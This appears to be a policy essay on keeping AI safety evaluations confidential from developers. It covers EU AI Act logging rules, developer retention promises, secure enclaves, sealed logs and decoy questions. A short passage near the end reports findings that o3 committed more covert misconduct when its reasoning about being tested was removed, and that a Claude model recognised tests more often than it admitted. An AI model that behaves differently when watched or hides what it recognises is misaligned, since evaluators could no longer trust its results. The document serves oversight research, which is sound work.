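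Logging therefore stays on unless the Commission asks the provider to disable it. Under the code of practice, by contrast, a signatory may not store test runs unless the evaluators agree. But the Commission's power covers more kinds of record. It can have a log of account names and times disabled, because such a log tracks the Commission's access even if it contains no questions. The code does not restrict logs of this kind.

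The words "to the extent necessary" are likely to cause the most argument. A provider could accept that it must stop storing prompts but insist on keeping connection records to detect a stolen login. The Commission could reply that the times and volume of its requests reveal the design of its test. They could compromise by letting the provider record failed logins and connections from unfamiliar addresses, but nothing about the Commission's successful requests. The regulation is only a few months old, so there has been little time to settle how much logging the Commission may switch off.

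An earlier, more strongly worded draft would have let the Commission require providers to "disable and remove" logging measures, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The final text no longer mentions removal, so a provider may leave its logging software in place, switch it off for the evaluation and switch it on again afterwards. This is more practical, since the same software may protect every other customer, but it makes it easier for logging to resume too early by accident. Both versions apply to logging measures rather than the logs themselves, so neither clearly obliges a provider to delete records it made before the order arrived.

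A provider that kept no logs would still learn something about the evaluation. The Commission's request must state its purpose and reasons, and the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider beforehand about its internal testing and safeguards. If the Commission appoints independent experts, the provider may object that they do not meet the criteria, so it has to know who they are. Their fields could suggest what the evaluation covers. If they are virologists, for example, it is probably not about computer networks.

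The regulation also allows the Commission to request more than an ordinary connection, including the model's weights, access to the machines that host the model, and the same access as the provider's own employees. If the Commission had the weights, it might not need to send its questions to the provider. Access to the hosting machines might let it check whether logging was really off, which is a separate technical problem.

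### Fines and the provider's right to see the evidence

The code of practice is voluntary, so it has no fines of its own, but the AI Act does. Each request for access must mention the fines for failing to provide it. The Act as adopted in 2024 capped these at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit would be €300 million.

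Article 2(3) sets no penalty for leaving the logs on. The Commission's best argument would be that its decision sets the conditions of access, so a provider that ignores one of them has not given the access requested. A provider caught with secret logs might answer that the Commission had full use of the model throughout. The Commission could strengthen its position by including the order to disable logging in the decision as one of the conditions.

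Trying to fine a provider could also lead the Commission to disclose material it had kept out of the logs. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply, up from 14 in the draft. If the provider then asks to see the evidence, the Commission must give it every document mentioned in the findings, with confidential information blacked out, under Article 8 of the regulation. If the findings relied on the model's answers to particular questions, the provider might need to see at least some of those questions to defend itself.

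The regulation deals with this partly by letting only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts read the unredacted file. They may not share its contents or use them outside the legal proceedings. If one of them joins the provider, or another company in the same market, within three years of the investigation's end, both must tell the Commission. The Commission can also withhold its own internal documents and, in exceptional cases, others.

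These safeguards cannot make an expert forget a test, but they restrict use as well as access. Article 2(3) is weaker in this respect because it restricts making records but does not bar a provider from using what it learns about the evaluation by other means.

### What developers promise

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared companies' practices with Appendix 3.5, partly from their own documents and partly from a survey.

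| Developer | Stated practice for outside testers in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Zero-data-retention settings, to prevent storage of content |
| OpenAI | Zero data retention on request, if technically feasible before release |
| Google DeepMind | No logging or retention of inputs and outputs; testers share them where both sides agree |
| xAI | No logging or retention of inputs and outputs |
| Z.ai, a Chinese developer | No logging or retention of inputs and outputs |
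| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | None mentioned |

OpenAI's answer is the hardest to reconcile with the code. Under Appendix 3.5, a developer needs permission to store a test, but testers who didn't want OpenAI to store theirs had to ask, and the company might refuse on technical grounds. Secrecy matters most for tests run before release. OpenAI could still comply by getting the tester's permission in the contract.

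The answers from Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai look firmer, but they are worded identically, which suggests that the companies chose a prepared survey answer. That answer omits details a tester would need, such as whether safety software still reads the prompts and whether crash reports or backups may contain them. Z.ai's promise is notable because one of its testers, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, belongs to a government ministry.

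The 2025 answers concern older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Since then Anthropic has introduced its 30-day retention rule, which covers Mythos 5. If that rule applied to UK AISI's July test, Anthropic would have held a copy of the traffic until late August. If UK AISI had negotiated zero retention, Anthropic would have needed the institute's transcripts to investigate. OpenAI has tried to preserve zero retention, but a tester might object to OpenAI's automated alerts.

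A tester cannot safely rely on a developer's answer from the previous year. The tester needs a written promise for each test, covering storage, automated analysis, connection data and the use of anything the developer learns.

### American and British agreements

The United States and the United Kingdom have published much less about the terms of their tests. NIST's announcement of CAISI's May 2026 agreements did not mention logging, but the agreements themselves may contain a rule about it, so the omission does not show that CAISI accepted logging. The White House has kept key documents about its separate testing framework secret.

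UK AISI wanted non-logging guarantees early on, but this does not show that every developer agreed to them. The EU code's drafters pointed out in 2025 that the institute had no regulation to enforce, so it depends on what companies will accept. A company can withhold a model before release, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

The companies' statements are the best public indication of what the two bodies have obtained. OpenAI named both CAISI and UK AISI among the outside testers of GPT-5, so its offer of zero retention on request presumably extended to them. Anthropic named UK AISI as a tester of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and said that outside evaluations used zero-retention settings. Neither statement shows what a government signed. OpenAI also said that testing before release took place under confidentiality agreements and that testers needed its approval to publish. If the same applied to governments,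 they might not be free to disclose their terms without the company's approval.

Both governments could publish their logging terms without revealing any test items. Developers already know what they have promised, so they would learn nothing new. Outsiders could see whether a test had any protection from the company it examined. Anthropic has argued publicly for close contact with both US CAISI and UK AISI, and in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* it credits their technical teams with having "materially improved the security of our systems". Such contact requires testers to share some of their findings, and published terms could specify which parts of a test they share and which parts the developer must not keep.

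## Ways to test a model without showing the developer the questions

Publishing the terms of a test would show outsiders what a developer had promised, but not whether it had kept its word. When a tester sends a question to a remote server, the answer looks the same whether or not the server saves a copy of the question. Visiting the data centre would help only a little, because an engineer could show the tester the settings on one machine on one day, but the tester would still have to trust the developer about the other machines, the backups and the next day's settings. The European Commission would have the same difficulty checking whether a provider had obeyed an order to switch off its logs.

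CNN reported in October 2026 that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called a CRISPR-like enzyme system announced by Anthropic "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying. According to The New York Times, Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them, but outsiders had only the company's statement as evidence.

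A tester that doesn't want to depend on such assurances can keep its questions where the developer cannot read them, or it can accept that the developer may log them and choose questions that make the log less useful.

### Running the model on machines the government controls

If a government runs its own copy of a model, the developer sees none of the questions or answers unless the tester shares them.

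CAISI does this with Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud computers, using DeepSeek's recommended settings. A tester that runs a model itself may set it up badly and get too low a score, so CAISI first reproduced DeepSeek's own published result on a public science test.

One of CAISI's tests was PortBench, an unpublished set of tasks in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% on it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, their scores were much closer, at 74% and 81%.

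DeepSeek's drop of 30 points on PortBench, the unpublished test, does not show that it had trained on the public test. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, dropped by 32 points, from 73% to 41%, so PortBench may be harder for less capable models. It revealed a difference in ability that the public test had mostly hidden.

To make this comparison, CAISI also had to test GPT-5.5, whose weights OpenAI does not release. It presumably sent the PortBench tasks to servers outside its control, where OpenAI might have been able to log them. A tester can limit this exposure by testing downloadable models first and hosted ones last. CAISI has continued to assess downloadable models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to a NIST list of updates.

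Developers are much less willing to hand over weights they keep secret. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unencrypted copy of a leading model's weights to keep a benchmark private. The government would need enough computers to run the model and would have to protect the copy from theft. After the incident of July 2026, UK AISI changed the security of its own test environment, and in October it said it still had work to do.

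### Nuclear testing in a classified setting

In April 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, began testing whether Claude 3 Sonnet would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top secret environment. Neither Axios nor Anthropic said who ran the machines, so this is a less certain example of government hosting than CAISI's tests.

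The project shows how a developer can benefit from a test without receiving a log of it. After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could receive. It also supplied example prompts, which Anthropic used to generate hundreds of artificial ones.

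Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories, and the NNSA checked its results. On the artificial prompts, the classifier flagged 94.8% of the questions about nuclear weapons and none of the harmless ones. It was less precise on real conversations, where it wrongly flagged some discussions of Middle East news.

A developer learns less from a list of warning signs alone than from discussing each attack with the tester. Anthropic said that sustained collaboration with CAISI and UK AISI, with daily contact at critical times, uncovered more complex weaknesses than single tests did. A tester could work this closely on the safeguards and still withhold a separate set of questions for judging the result.

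Such projects also depend on politics. On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (AP, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). The Department of Energy then reviewed its contracts with the company and its uses of the technology, according to Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*. It is unclear whether the testing of Anthropic's models on nuclear topics continued.

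### How a secure enclave hides the questions

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer, designed so that the machine's operator cannot read its contents. It lets a developer and a tester put their secrets on the same machine without showing them to each other. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so an operator who copied the memory would get only scrambled data.

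Even with encryption, the software inside the enclave could copy the questions and send them out, so the tester needs attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software is running. As each layer of software loads, the machine computes that layer's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs these fingerprints with a secret key that its manufacturer built in. The tester compares them with the fingerprints of software it trusts and sends its questions only if they match. It also includes a new random number in its request for the proof, so nobody can answer with an old one.

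Trask and colleagues describe a test in an enclave as follows:

1. The developer and the tester agree on the test, and one of them rents a machine with an enclave. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation and checks it.
3. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The tester uploads the questions and any grading code. Encryption protects both uploads.
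4. Each side reviews the other's code, which may have secret parts blacked out. A program confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
5. When both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever the two sides chose in advance. It then shuts down.

The developer can still learn a little. It knows who is testing the model and when, can read the unredacted parts of the tester's code, and may be able to see how long the test takes. But it does not get the text of the questions, which would be the most useful part of a log.

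### Trials with real organisations

The first trial, in 2024, involved UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the participants used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's secret ones, and five rows from a public biology dataset in place of UK AISI's confidential questions. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data and running the test took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and the participants spent the rest preparing and approving the test.

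OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 trial did not protect anyone's real secrets. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a second trial that did protect real secrets. This trial tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of the company's smaller models, on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud.

The questions came from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark produced by the industry consortium MLCommons. Nobody had given them to a model before, and they covered dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, encrypted the questions, then decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran another test with its own private questions.

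Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) wrote in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google could not see the questions and the evaluators could not see the weights. But Trask and colleagues admit several gaps in the protection. Google's engineers could not easily remove all the company's private functions from the code that ran the model, so AVERI had to accept some code it could not inspect or check against the agreed list. Outsiders also could not rebuild the exact operating system to confirm its fingerprint, and the trial relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the attestation.

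Google therefore owned the model, ran the cloud and helped vouch for the enclave. The protection depends on the cloud company and the chip maker not working together against the user. That is a reasonable assumption when the cloud company has no stake in the test, but here the tester was trying to hide its questions from the cloud company. A government tester would get better protection by renting the enclave from a company that does not develop the model.

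### Costs and physical attacks

Trask and colleagues put the loss of computing speed at under 5%, but they took this figure from Nvidia rather than measuring it in the trial. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) reported a much higher overhead from an earlier experiment, which ran a small Llama model in an enclave on an ordinary processor, without the specialised chips that normally run AI models.

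| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| The same number of processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Specialised AI chip, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

At these speeds, producing 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the AI chip. Most of the difference comes from the ordinary processor, since the enclave only roughly doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave on a suitable AI chip to cost perhaps five times as much as normal use, still far more than Nvidia's figure suggests. They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a test of academic knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the full version, so a tester using it would have underestimated what the model could do.

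For larger models, the encryption would also have to cover the connections between chips. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 H100 chips just to hold its weights, whereas the Gemini trial used one. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned in 2024 that the timing of messages between chips might also reveal secrets about the model.

People with physical access to a machine can sometimes defeat an enclave. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks published in 2025, in which an attacker fits a small device between the computer and its memory. Both attacks work because current enclaves encrypt the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text each time. Guards at a data centre make it hard for a thief to install such a device, but they would not stop a developer that owned the data centre.

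Nvidia's protection for its AI chips does not cover sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip to probe its connections, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). The protection also depends on an Intel or AMD processor, which holds the data before passing it to the AI chip. Researchers have repeatedly found security flaws in both companies' enclaves.

Companies already offer enclaves commercially. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft runs a language model service inside one and lets users verify which model and software versions it has approved. Anthropic has published a design for a similar service. CAISI has a research agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined, and NIST said the agreement would use OpenMined's software for tests that protect both developers and data owners.

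### Checking that the public gets the tested model

Hiding the questions doesn't stop a developer from submitting a safer model than the one it later releases. To detect this, Schnabl and colleagues propose that the enclave publish a signed record after a test, containing the result and the fingerprints of the model and the test. When the public uses the model through another enclave, that enclave checks that the model's fingerprint matches the one in the record.

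The public record reveals neither the weights nor the questions. A government running a model on its own machines could also publish the model's fingerprint. But the method works only if the developer serves the public from enclaves too, which would be a much larger undertaking than using one for a test. Any change to the weights also changes the fingerprint, so even a minor update would require a new test or an explanation from the developer.

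### Tests that look inside a model

Some tests can't be done only by sending questions and reading answers. Apollo Research describes one on OpenAI's o3 in which researchers edited the model's written reasoning. When they removed passages in which the model considered whether it was in a test, its rate of covert misconduct rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they added such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

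Other tests examine activations, the numbers that a model computes while it forms an answer. Anthropic examined these in Claude Mythos Preview and found signs that the model recognised a test in 6.5% of cases, although it mentioned this in only 0.8%. Testers may also want to change the activations, or train the model further to see what it can then do.

This work is best done on government-controlled machines, because a tester who has the weights can run any of these experiments without showing them to the developer. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes an alternative in which the tester can run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights. An enclave could make this possible by analysing the model's activations internally and releasing only a summary.

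But this kind of work is exploratory, and an enclave allows only code that both sides have approved. If a tester revised its code 20 times and each approval took as long as in the 2024 trial, the approvals alone would take about nine hours. Charnock and colleagues point out that everyone involved has to be online at the same time. They also report that UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would leave little time for repeated approvals.

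The developer may also want to restrict the results. Charnock and colleagues warn that the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next words can reveal details of its design. The developer may therefore let a tester study the model's internals but not take away the numbers the tester needs.

Agent tests are hard to run in an enclave for a different reason, which is that the agent needs tools and a simulated network, while the enclave has to block or restrict messages to the outside. The whole simulated network might therefore have to run inside the enclave. Trask and colleagues suggest that an enclave could help with such tests by shutting down if a model altered its own software. In their design, however, the machine takes the fingerprints as the software loads, so it would have to keep checking them to detect a later change.

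### Sealed logs held by a third party

If a test causes harm, investigators need the text of what the model did. An independent custodian could keep a sealed log that neither the developer nor the tester could read alone. The custodian might be a court officer, an auditor or another government body.

The tester's software would encrypt each question and answer and send a copy to the custodian. It would also send the developer a hash of each day's log. If anyone later changed a word of the log, the hash would no longer match, so the developer could trust the log without having seen it. The hash would not prove that the tester had left nothing out when recording the log, but the developer could compare the number of entries with its own count of requests.

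The developer, the tester and the custodian could each hold one part of the key to the log, with any two parts enough to open it. If a tester had caused an incident and refused to cooperate, the developer and the custodian could still open the log, and the tester and the custodian could do so if the developer refused. The custodian would have to be independent of both sides, since it could open the log with either of them.

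A contract would need to specify which events justify opening the log, who may read it and how much of it they may see. In the CIA's case, a search for particular documents grew into a keyword search of all the majority staff's emails. A custodian could prevent a similar expansion by releasing only the runs connected with the incident. Keeping the log for a year would be safer than keeping it for 30 days, because Anthropic took about seven months to find the intrusion of January 2026.

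Storage would be cheap. Even at 10 kilobytes each, the 212,000 messages from UK AISI's July test would take only about two gigabytes. Most of the money would go to employing a custodian with the right security clearances and someone available to respond quickly. A sealed log can't stop an incident in progress, so the tester would still need live monitoring.

The main weakness of a sealed log is that the developer can still keep another log on its own servers. The sealed log removes the developer's best reason for wanting a copy, but only an enclave or government-controlled machines can prevent the developer from seeing the questions.

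The arrangements differ both in what they let a tester examine and in what they leave for an investigation.

| Arrangement | Access to the model's internals | Record available after an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers with zero data retention | Only what the developer provides | The tester's copy, if it kept one |
| Government-controlled machines | Full, if the government has the weights | Everything the tester chose to record |
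| Secure enclave | Possible, using code both sides approved | Only what the two sides agreed to save before the enclave shut down |
| Developer's servers with a sealed log | Only what the developer provides | A full copy that neither side can alter unnoticed |

An enclave that destroys everything when it shuts down is a poor choice for a risky agent test, because no full record remains of what the agent did. The two sides can preserve one by having the enclave encrypt a full transcript and send it to the custodian before shutting down.

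### Making a log less useful

A tester that has to use the developer's servers can make logged questions less useful, most directly by retiring each question after one use. Otherwise, a developer that logs several rounds of testing from the same question bank can collect most of it. The tester can then publish the retired questions so that outsiders can judge whether the test was fair. Retiring questions is harder with long agent tasks, since replacements may take experts weeks to build. An enclave could reduce this work, because questions the developer has never seen can be reused.

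The tester can also hold back a fresh set of questions for the final score. In *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, Kelley (2026) reported in July on a US programme that will grade models on "exclusive data". Such data stops being exclusive once the tester sends it to a developer's server. A developer whose model does badly may suspect that the tester picked the hardest questions after seeing the model's answers. To rule this out, the tester can publish a hash of the fresh set before the test begins. CAISI similarly committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing DeepSeek's results.

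Decoy queries are questions that the tester sends but does not count. Suppose a tester mixes 200 real questions with 800 decoys. An employee of the developer who read 50 of them at random would see about 10 real ones on average, and would struggle to tell which subjects the tester cared about. But a developer that trained a model on all 1,000 would still cover every real question. Decoys hide a tester's interests better than they prevent contamination, and in this example they make the test five times as large.

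The decoys also have to look real. If the tester repeats each real question 20 times and each decoy once, the developer can tell them apart by counting. In an agent test, a convincing decoy might need its own simulated network, so the method is practical mainly for short questions.

Decoys can also help check a promise not to train on the log. The tester could invent a fact, such as a six-digit registration number for a fictional boat, include it in several decoys and nowhere else, and later ask the developer's next model for the number. A model that wasn't trained on the number would have about a one-in-a-million chance of guessing it, so a right answer would be strong evidence that the text had entered the training data. A wrong answer would prove little, because models can't reproduce much of their training data and a developer can use a log without training on its exact words.

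### Testing again through ordinary accounts

After a model's release, a tester can buy ordinary accounts and repeat part of the test as a customer. This can show whether the developer gave the official tester a different service from the one customers get, and whether the model has changed since the test. Portland's officials had a similar aim when they compared inspections Uber could recognise with ones it could not.

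A comparison between the official test account and ordinary accounts is fair only if all of them use the same version of the model with the same safeguards. The tester should make both runs on the same day, because an update between them might account for a difference in the results. Many official tests switch the safeguards off, so the tester also needs an official run with them on. If the model refuses 95 of 100 dangerous requests from the official account but only 80 of the same 100 from ordinary accounts, the tester should ask the developer for an explanation.

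To avoid being recognized, the tester would have to use different names, payment methods and network addresses, and reword its questions. A developer might complain that this breaks its terms of service, so the testing agreement should allow it in advance without giving dates.

Retesting cannot replace a test before release, because it happens after the public already has the model. Charnock and colleagues add that a released model's safeguards can hide its capabilities, and that limits on requests may leave the tester with too little data. If an account can send 100 requests a day, a test of 3,000 requests takes a month with one account or three days with ten.

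The developer's security systems may also close the accounts, because testing for dangerous answers looks much like seeking them. That would end the test early but give the tester some evidence of how quickly the developer stops a real attacker.
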